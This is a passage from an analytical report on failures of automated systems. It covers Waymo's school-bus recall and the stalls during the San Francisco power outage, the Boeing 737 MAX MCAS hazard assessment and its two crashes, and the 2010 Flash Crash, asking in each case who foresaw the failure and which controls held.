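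Waymo said the older feature had not caused this behavior before the new predictions were introduced. Like Cruise's pullover, the feature was meant to keep the road clear for others. The fix gave staying put for a school bus priority over getting out of its way.

The recall probably addressed only one of several reasons the cars passed buses. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations either had another cause or were missing from Waymo's count. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Blad, but Waymo did not release the faulty version until August 20.

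### Why testing did not settle it

Waymo has not said publicly why its tests missed the fault, and it left the "cause" section of the recall form blank, but the way the fault occurred suggests an explanation. A simple test of the school bus rule places a bus with flashing lights in the road and checks that the car stops. In these failures, the car had stopped or was slowing to a stop before it made the mistake. To catch the mistake, a test had to keep running until the bus pulled in its stop arm, with the bus placed so that the new software would treat the car as an obstruction. Engineers also had to repeat such tests after changing the prediction software, which seems unrelated to school buses.

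An analyst using STPA could easily have listed "proceed while the stop arm is out" as an unsafe command. Finding the sequence of software decisions that leads to that command is much harder. FMEA would have helped little because no component had failed.

Waymo's monitoring worked better than its tests. The company dates the first known case to September 22, about a week after the new version reached most cars. Its engineers found the cause in October. On October 30 its Field Safety Committee ordered an urgent update, and every affected car had it by November 17. Waymo followed the cycle of release, monitoring and revision that the 2023 paper describes, and completed it in weeks, while Tesla's Autopilot recall took years.

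But the cars kept driving near schools while Waymo prepared and installed the fix. Before deciding on a recall, the company's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison helps show how much risk the cars added, but it doesn't justify exposing children at bus stops to that risk for several more weeks.

Waymo was more cautious about a later fault. In 2026 it found that its cars might enter closed freeway construction zones and keep going at speed. It restricted freeway driving while it worked on new software, according to NHTSA. Keeping cars off the road during school hours would have been a similar measure, and a stronger control than a software update not yet proven on the road.

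### Violations after the fix

The Austin school district's lawyers argued in November that the update was "clearly not working," because five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to reassure them on November 5. Their conclusion was premature because Waymo was still installing the update on November 14, the date the district's videos end according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

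Later incidents are better evidence. Talk1370 reported that the district had counted 23 violations by late January 2026, and that federal investigators added another from March 25 to their inquiry. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

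Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is some evidence of improvement, but school buses hardly run in the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it.

One later incident had a different cause from the recalled fault. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes the sequence. The recall could not have prevented this, because the software had stopped the car correctly and the car drove on only after the worker's wrong answer.

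Five human drivers passed the same bus. The school district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year across Austin, so Waymo's cars account for a tiny share. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of stopped school buses every week and handle them better than people do. That may be true, but checking it requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered, and NHTSA has asked Waymo for its number.

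The NTSB was still investigating in November 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the inquiry opened in January 2026.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at the intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of them.

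More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a March 2026 city hearing. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, one at the substation.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. The company wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat them as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, when it had fewer cars.

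The check is sensible for a single car, which stops, waits briefly while a worker looks at the scene and answers, and then moves on. During the power cut, many cars reached dark traffic lights at about the same time, and their requests formed a backlog. Cars waited where they had stopped, sometimes in a traffic lane, and added to the congestion.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 cars each request help once an hour and the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. About 17 requests arrive each minute, so the staff can keep up. If the power then fails and each moving car requests help every ten minutes, requests jump to 100 a minute and a backlog grows. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the backlog levels off once only 400 cars are still moving. The other 600 are stopped in the street, each for about 15 minutes.

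Data from ordinary days would have suggested that Waymo had more than enough staff to help its cars, because requests on those days are mostly unrelated. During a power cut, the whole fleet may need help for the same reason. An estimate based on ordinary days would miss this by treating the requests as independent, a false assumption that can also make a fault tree inaccurate. Trading algorithms create a similar problem when they all react to the same fall in prices.

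Analyzing one car at a time also makes the hazard look trivial, since the worst effect of a slow answer is a short delay. The hazard becomes severe when many cars wait for permission from the same office at once. Human drivers make plenty of mistakes at dark traffic lights, but each decides independently when to go.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote workers might have had to free particular cars first. He suspected that companies have too few people to answer requests and also handle the queue badly. Waymo later told the city that it had created a system for prioritizing problems, which fits his suspicion about the queue.

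After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests for human confirmation, but it also removes a human check. The wrong answer a person gave in Austin three weeks later suggests that the check was less reliable than it seemed.

The change helps less in other emergencies. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks at once, leaving cars in need of remote help but unable to reach the people who provide it. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. At the city's hearing, Waymo would not disclose how many remote workers it has for each car, so outsiders can't estimate how large an emergency its staff could handle.

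### Who had warned about stalled cars

San Francisco's transport agencies had raised the problem almost three years earlier, when they wrote in January 2023 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether robotaxi companies may carry paying passengers. They described driverless cars stopping unexpectedly in traffic and holding up buses, and asked the commission to let the companies expand only in steps. By August, the city's fire department had reported more than 50 cases of driverless cars getting in the way of its crews. The commission voted that month to let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides throughout the city at all hours.

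Many of those complaints concerned Cruise, and they mostly described cars stalling alone or in small groups. They still predicted the most serious harm of the power cut, which was stalled cars delaying emergency crews.

Smith and Matt Wansley gave the closest warning about the mechanism. Smith recalls that they called for emergency planning that covered "overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews," lost communications and roads obstructed by automated vehicles. Earlier in 2025, Smith had written that he did not know what a Waymo car does while it waits for remote help, and that it might just pause in a traffic lane. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for transport emergencies, but its advice was too general for Waymo to know from it what to fix.

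### Waymo's crash record

Waymo answers criticism of these events by pointing to its overall safety record. It told CBS News that its cars have one-fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers, and one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians. The company also claims 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

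Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo explained the method in a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They studied 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared Waymo's reported crashes with a human crash rate for the same areas, which they estimated from police records and adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

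The main criticism is that the human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would probably do better than the average. The adjustment for unreported crashes is also an estimate, and Waymo employees made the comparison. These problems could shrink the advantage, but their effect would have to be very large to erase a fivefold difference.

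The data are much weaker on deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, and Waymo's cars had covered 127 million miles without a driver by the end of September 2025. The national rate would mean one or two deaths over that distance, so a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

Crash rates also leave out most of what went wrong here. Waymo reported no collisions from the recalled school bus fault, so the 12 citations don't affect its crash record. The record also doesn't include the time an ambulance spends stuck behind a stalled robotaxi. Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on an average day and still create a new danger when they all stop at once.

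### The five questions

1. *Did anyone foresee the failure?* Passing a stopped school bus is a hazard that traffic law already names, so people had foreseen it in kind. No public document from before the incidents describes a car stopping for a bus and then leaving to get out of its way. For the power cut, Smith and Wansley had named the central problem of overwhelmed remote staff, but they didn't describe the confirmation requests at dark traffic lights.

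2. *Who foresaw it?* San Francisco's transport agencies and fire department warned about stalled cars, and the two legal scholars warned about remote assistance. Waymo's engineers had also planned for school buses and dark traffic lights.

3. *Did the developer's own analysis contain it?* In part. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked during smaller outages, so it knew that a power cut would produce requests. Whether it had estimated how many would come from a citywide one is not public.

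4. *How severe and how likely did that analysis rate it?* Waymo has published no ratings. It kept its cars running at school hours after finding the fault, which implies that it considered the risk tolerable for as long as the update took.

5. *Which control did the developer assign to it, and did the control hold?* For school buses, Waymo relied on the driving software and sometimes on a remote worker, and each failed at least once. For dark traffic lights it relied on the four-way-stop rule and remote confirmation. The confirmation checks held while few cars needed them at once.

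## The Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software, 2018 and 2019

This report covers the Boeing 737 MAX alongside self-driving cars because the airliner had software that could move part of the tail without a command from its two pilots. The software did so in two crashes that killed 346 people. Investigators also published much of what Boeing's engineers had written about the software's hazards, including the kind of severity ratings that the car companies kept private.

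Most of the evidence comes from three documents. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) covers Boeing's hazard assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) was written by specialists from NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and nine foreign regulators. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes internal emails. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so its judgments of motive deserve more caution than the emails.

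### What MCAS was for

In 2011, under pressure from Airbus's more efficient A320, Boeing chose to modify the 737 instead of designing a new airplane. The new engines were too big for the old position under the low wings, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose tend to rise further at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a tight test turn at high speed, the control column also became easier to pull when FAA rules required steady resistance.

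Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, and it then turned to software. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the large movable surface on the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or "trim," the stabilizer so that the airplane holds its attitude without constant force on the column.

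MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It pushed the nose down when the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, and moved the stabilizer back when the angle fell. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the measured angle was still too high.

The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor jammed at a high reading, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down for as long as the pilots flew by hand with the flaps up.

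Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. Flight tests then showed that the airplane behaved unacceptably at low speed when close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and in March 2016 the company extended MCAS to low speeds. The final version could move the stabilizer more than four times as far as stated in the initial safety analysis. On the accident flights, MCAS first moved the stabilizer for 9 or 10 seconds, or about 2.5 degrees at its rate of 0.27 degrees per second.

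### The ratings

Boeing's engineers had considered the failure that later occurred, in which MCAS unnecessarily moves the stabilizer to its limit. They rated the hazard differently for different flight conditions. The table also shows the probability limit for each rating. The limit for "major" is the customary one in aviation, and the other two come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review.

| Failure | Flight conditions | Rating | Highest acceptable probability |
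|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS activates when it should not | Normal | Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| MCAS activates when it should not | A wider range, rarely reached | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| MCAS does not work when needed | Any | Minor | 1 in 1,000 |

A "major" failure may reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload, but the pilots are expected to cope. The highest grade, above "hazardous," is "catastrophic," with a customary limit of one failure per billion flight hours. Designers must also ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure.

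Boeing met the limit for "hazardous" partly through an unusual calculation. It assumed the airplane would be in the wider range of conditions only one-thousandth of the time, and multiplied this by the probability that the system would fail. The system itself could then fail as often as once in 10,000 and still meet a limit of one in 10 million. The reviewers objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and wasn't meant for this purpose.

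Even if the calculation was valid, it covered only the rare conditions. In normal flight, safety depended on the "major" rating being right.

### Four seconds to respond

Boeing told the NTSB it had assumed that pilots would easily recognize an unwanted movement and counter it with the ordinary controls, and that this would not take exceptional skill or strength. It said it had also assumed that they would immediately trim away any extra force on the column and follow memorized emergency procedures.

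If the stabilizer kept moving, Boeing expected 737 pilots to recognize a "runaway stabilizer," an emergency they already trained for. The procedure includes flipping two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim and stop MCAS, and then trimming with a hand wheel.

Pilots were expected to notice the problem in one second and react in three more. In those four seconds, MCAS would move the stabilizer just over one degree, less than half of its full movement, which Boeing considered easy to overcome.

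Those numbers came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who must wait a few seconds before correcting a fault to make the test realistic. Unlike an airline pilot on a routine flight, a test pilot knows which fault is coming. The three-second figure goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the guidance. It cited a 2013 NASA study in which working airline pilots took much longer to respond, even to events they expected.

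Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabilizer move at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would command. The pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. Boeing said it wanted to measure their reaction to the movement, whatever had caused it.

If the software activated by mistake in flight, the most likely cause would be a false angle-of-attack reading, which also sets off other alarms. It triggers the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side, so the displays warn that the two sides disagree. Boeing's tests included none of these effects, so the pilots in the simulator had only one problem to notice. A crew with a failed sensor would have several urgent problems at once, and a checklist for more than one of them.

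### How one assumption removed the second sensor

A hazard's severity rating determines how much protection designers must build. Boeing's rating for an MCAS failure assumed that the pilots would respond successfully in four seconds. The failure would then only add to their work, which made it a "major" hazard. Boeing therefore had to meet only the requirements for that rating, and it built a system that did not compare the two sensors or limit its own total effect, leaving the pilots as the main protection.

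According to notes from a May 2014 meeting at Boeing, a failure of MCAS to work was rated minor if a light warned the pilots and major if nothing did. Boeing had dropped its plan for a separate MCAS light and instead used an existing warning light for the speed trim system, of which MCAS was formally a part.

Rating a hazard by how a typical crew responds also leaves out the crews that respond too slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad sensor triggers MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours and one crew in 100 reacts too slowly to recover. The result would be one crash per 10 million flight hours, 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. To stay within that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could be too slow, and a handful of simulator sessions can't establish a rate that low.

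Relying on pilots first also went against Boeing's own instructions for safe design, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Like the US military's standard, those instructions put design changes and warnings ahead of relying on people.

### Why the analysis missed repeated activations

Boeing concluded that several unwanted MCAS activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would fully correct each of them, returning the stabilizer to the same safe position before the next began. But if the pilots corrected only part of each activation, the uncorrected movement would add up, and the stabilizer could travel far beyond the limit for a single activation. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) argues that repetition gave MCAS effectively unlimited authority, so Boeing should have rated the failure "hazardous."

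In 2016, Boeing changed when MCAS could activate. The NTSB reports that Boeing's pilots evaluated the new version in a simulator and left its hazard rating unchanged. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, therefore slightly overstated the problem when he wrote that Boeing had not revisited its hazard analysis (Ladkin, 2020). But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any software version after the one that covered only high speeds, which Boeing had decided were the critical case.

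Boeing also analyzed combinations of failures across the whole airplane. For the angle-of-attack sensors, this analysis examined only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already classed that case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. A false reading from one sensor had been a less serious failure on earlier 737s, and nobody checked whether MCAS had made it deadly.

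The certification rules made it easier to overlook the sensors' effect on MCAS. For a modified airplane, Boeing had to examine each change and the parts it affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not require Boeing to examine how they affected MCAS.

### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The pilots countered it each time, but the last few corrections were too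 small. The airplane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The same airplane had nearly the same emergency the day before, with a different crew. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat worked out what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

On March 10, 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, its left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to trim back up about three seconds later, some 12 seconds after MCAS activated, which was three times as long as Boeing had allowed. He only partly corrected this first activation, so although he fully countered the second, the airplane was still out of trim.

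The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer pushing the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. Without electric trim, they could correct the stabilizer only with the hand wheel, which becomes harder to turn as the airplane flies faster and further out of trim. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel when the international reviewers tried it.

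The data suggest that the crew had turned the electric trim back on by about half a minute before impact. They briefly trimmed the nose up twice. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the airplane dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alarms at once would affect the pilots. The board noted that the assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance and that Boeing used them for all its models. It therefore asked the FAA to have the same assumptions checked on other manufacturers' airplanes.

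### What Boeing's staff had asked

Several people at Boeing nearly identified the problem before the MAX carried passengers. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the software and found the result "catastrophic." Boeing recorded this finding in a 2015 internal document, which also gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds, and repeated the finding in later versions. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing never told the FAA about it.

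The slow response shows that Boeing knew how much depended on the typical figure, since a delay of a few seconds raised the severity by two grades. One slow response doesn't prove that the figure was wrong.

In December 2015, a Boeing authorized representative, an employee who approves parts of a design on the FAA's behalf, asked by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures." In June 2016, engineers asked how false sensor data would affect MCAS and whether pilots could counter repeated activations. The committee found that colleagues did not investigate these concerns thoroughly enough and dismissed some of them. Boeing did not pass the concerns on to the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to.

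The questions had evidently not reached the project's chief engineer, Michael Teal, who was best placed to act on them. He told the committee that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

After the crashes, the FAA (2022) listed the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabilizer movement as its first three safety issues. Boeing staff had raised concerns about the single sensor and the repeated commands years earlier. The company has since changed MCAS to use both sensors.

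### What the FAA knew

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. In a 2020 letter to the committee, its lawyer wrote that employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system many times, by name, and had called it new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agrees that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but says the certification documents would not have shown FAA engineers which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. Boeing had spread the description across several documents and did not update some of them for the low-speed version. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design.

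These accounts are compatible, because a regulator can know that a system exists without knowing what makes it dangerous. The FAA would also have had difficulty finding out. Its office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organization that handled certification on the agency's behalf. The FAA first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then handed them to that organization.

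Boeing also had a reason to make MCAS sound familiar, because it wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record the concern that if staff presented MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact." The staff agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim. That was technically accurate, and some engineers did not consider MCAS new because a military tanker already used a version of it. But the reviewers thought the differences between the two versions were important enough to bring to the FAA's attention.

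At about 8 a.m. on March 30, 2016, Boeing's managers approved the low-speed redesign. At 11:16 a.m., the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that manuals should give pilots what they need to fly the airplane and leave out unnecessary system details. The case for short manuals is good in general, but weak when the pilot is the main protection against a system's failure.

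### Maintenance and the pilots

Indonesia's investigators attributed the Lion Air crash to a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, Euronews (2019) reported. A mechanic had fitted a faulty secondhand sensor the day before the crash, and the photos he supplied as proof of the repair showed a different airplane. The captain of the earlier flight reported the airspeed and altitude warnings but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches, so the next crew lacked the most useful clue. Soerjanto Tjahjono, who headed the investigation agency, said that avoiding any one of the nine contributing factors might have prevented the crash, according to ANTARA's *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610*.

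He may well be right about that flight, but the maintenance errors explain only why one sensor on one airplane was wrong. The Ethiopian airplane also had wrong sensor readings, though it had no known technical problems before takeoff. Sensors on the outside of an airplane will sometimes fail, however well mechanics maintain them.

The argument about the pilots is stronger, since the first Lion Air crew survived the failure. The Ethiopian crew also had more warning. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. These described repeated nose-down movements caused by a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to leave the stabilizer trim switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The order did not name MCAS.

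The Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer more than 4,200, so inexperience explains little of that crash. The Ethiopian Airlines captain had over 5,500 hours, but the first officer had only 207 and had gone straight to the MAX. Boeing had assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced on the previous model.

Whether the hazard analysis was sound depends on how often ordinary crews would fail to save the airplane. Two of these three crews failed, and the third had an extra pilot to help. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but they are very hard to reconcile with a rating that assumed the pilots would succeed.

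### The five questions

1. *Did anyone foresee the failure?* In kind, yes, and nearly in detail. Boeing had analyzed an unintended activation, and its staff had separately discussed false sensor data, repeated activations and a slow pilot. No public document from before the Lion Air crash combines these with the other alarms. The FAA's November 2018 order described the mechanism, so the Ethiopian crash was foreseen in detail.

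2. *Who foresaw it?* Mainly Boeing's engineers and test pilots. FAA researchers had warned in 1996 that secondary alarms can make it hard for a crew to identify the original fault. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found existing ways of assessing human error unsatisfactory.

3. *Did the developer's own analysis contain it?* Partly. It covered an unwanted activation to the full limit, but not the alarms that come with a failed sensor, and it treated repeated activations as no worse than one.

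4. *How severe and how likely did that analysis rate it?* "Major" and remote in normal flight, "hazardous" in rarer conditions. Boeing had seen a "catastrophic" result in its own simulator when the pilot was slow.

5. *Which control did the developer assign to it, and did the control hold?* Boeing assigned the pilots, who saved one flight out of three. After the first crash, the FAA kept the same control and added instructions. It grounded the MAX three days after the second.

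## The 2010 Flash Crash and the Knight Capital trading loss, 2012

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in just over half an hour, although the trading programs behind the fall seem to have worked as their owners intended. On August 1, 2012, a faulty program at the brokerage Knight Capital mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars of shares, costing the firm more than $460 million.

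Knight's engineers could have found the fault by examining their own system. The 2010 crash came from different firms' programs reacting to one another, so examining any one of them would not have revealed the problem. Waymo's stalled robotaxis also failed together, but Waymo ran them all and could have analyzed them as a fleet. No one was responsible for analyzing the market's trading programs together, and the same may be true of groups of AI agents from different developers.

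Between the two events, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, adopted a rule requiring brokers to guard against errors in their own trading systems. The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year when its program failed.

### How the Flash Crash unfolded

In autumn 2010, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report on the crash. It traces the fall in prices to the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 stock index. Investors use the E-mini to bet on the whole market, or to protect themselves against a fall, without trading 500 separate stocks.

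At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, with investors already nervous about Greek government debt, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. In *The Telltale Trade*, Daly identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time."

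Volume was a bad guide to how fast to sell that afternoon, though tying sales to it makes sense on most days, because heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers. Many of the first contracts went to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds. These firms never hold many contracts for long, so they soon began selling too. Other buyers were scarce, and the fast traders increasingly sold to one another. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds just before the low, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. Each trade added to the volume, and the selling algorithm sold faster in response.

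A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to runaway selling. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *k* times within the minute. If the algorithm sold *S* contracts in the last minute, it will sell 0.09 × (10,000 + *kS*) in the next. Its sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute when *k* is 1, about 1,640 when *k* is 5, and 9,000 when *k* is 10. Once *k* exceeds about 11, they grow every minute without limit, though a real seller would run out of contracts or buyers. Because *k* depends entirely on other firms' programs, the fund company could not have learned from its own algorithm whether the rule was safe.

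By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace, the algorithm alone would have sold 1,050 contracts in 23 seconds.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, then paused trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade of further sales. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

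Many stocks kept falling. Some firms had been buying cheap futures while selling the matching shares, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market. According to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after E-mini trading resumed. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed its trading in falling stocks, but orders then went to other exchanges that may have had fewer buyers and were not fully coordinated with it.

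Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 level. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors' orders, including standing instructions to sell if a price dropped. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. The exchanges canceled the most extreme trades.

### Disputes over the cause

In October 2010, the exchange objected to the joint report. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the algorithm was running. It also said that more than half of the sales took place while the price was rising.

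The comparison with volume is weak because much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. A more useful comparison is with the number of contracts intermediaries were willing to hold. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before it, and found that the combined holdings of high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The fund company was selling more than twelve times as many.

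The exchange's point about timing is better. After the five-second pause, the algorithm sold about 40,000 more contracts and the price still went up, so a sale of that size didn't have to cause a crash. The outcome depended partly on how many buyers were present, and the pause gave them time to appear. According to the joint report, the same company had sold a similar amount earlier, using manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

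High-frequency traders received much of the public blame. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the previous three days. Traders they classed as market makers, who traded much less, did change their behavior. On this evidence, the high-frequency traders did not suddenly abandon their usual practice in the futures market, but a program that behaves as it does every day can still add to a crash when conditions around it change. The study isn't fully independent of the official account, since the researchers had worked for the CFTC and the joint report drew on an early version of their analysis.

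Outsiders disagreed about how aggressively the fund company had sold. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the company's algorithm never accepted a buyer's price and only waited for buyers to accept its own. Kirilenko and colleagues note that a later academic study found the algorithm did each with about half of its orders. That weakens Nanex's defense of the algorithm, though orders that wait for buyers can also push a price down if they keep arriving.

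Another explanation emerged in 2015, when US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders believe that many people want to sell. The CFTC alleged that on May 6 his program kept up about $200 million of selling pressure, at times a fifth or more of all visible sell orders.

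Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. His plea doesn't show that he caused the crash. He switched the program off at about 2:40, several minutes before the low, and he had used it on many other days when nothing similar happened. He probably made a fragile market somewhat worse. The large sale explains more of the crash, because it continued through the steepest part of the fall and was far larger than the intermediaries were prepared to hold.

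### What experts had written before May 2010

The closest warning came 22 years before the Flash Crash, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average of large US companies fell 22.6 percent on October 19, 1987. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, partly blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy in which large investors automatically sold futures and stocks as prices fell. The task force called this "mechanical, price-insensitive selling." A handful of firms did most of it. On the day of the 1987 crash, three of them sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion.

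The Brady report also explains how trading between the two markets spread the selling from futures to stocks. It describes an "illusion of liquidity," in which investors assumed they could always find buyers and made plans that failed when many of them sold at once. All of this happened again in 2010, when a selling program ignored price, sales were concentrated in index futures, the selling spread to stocks, and buyers suddenly became scarce.

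The feedback differed from that of 1987, when falling prices caused the programs to sell more. In 2010, the fund company's algorithm sold more because volume rose, and volume rose partly because fast traders were passing contracts among themselves. The Brady report could not have described that interaction, since high-frequency trading barely existed when it was written. Even so, it gave anyone designing a later selling program good reason to ask what the program would do if the price collapsed.

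Economists had also shown in theory that a market can crash without bad news. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang, in which intermediaries keep only enough capacity for ordinary imbalances because staying ready to trade is costly. If too many sell orders arrive at once, the price has to drop sharply before anyone will take them. The model fits the E-mini market well, but it doesn't describe particular algorithms.

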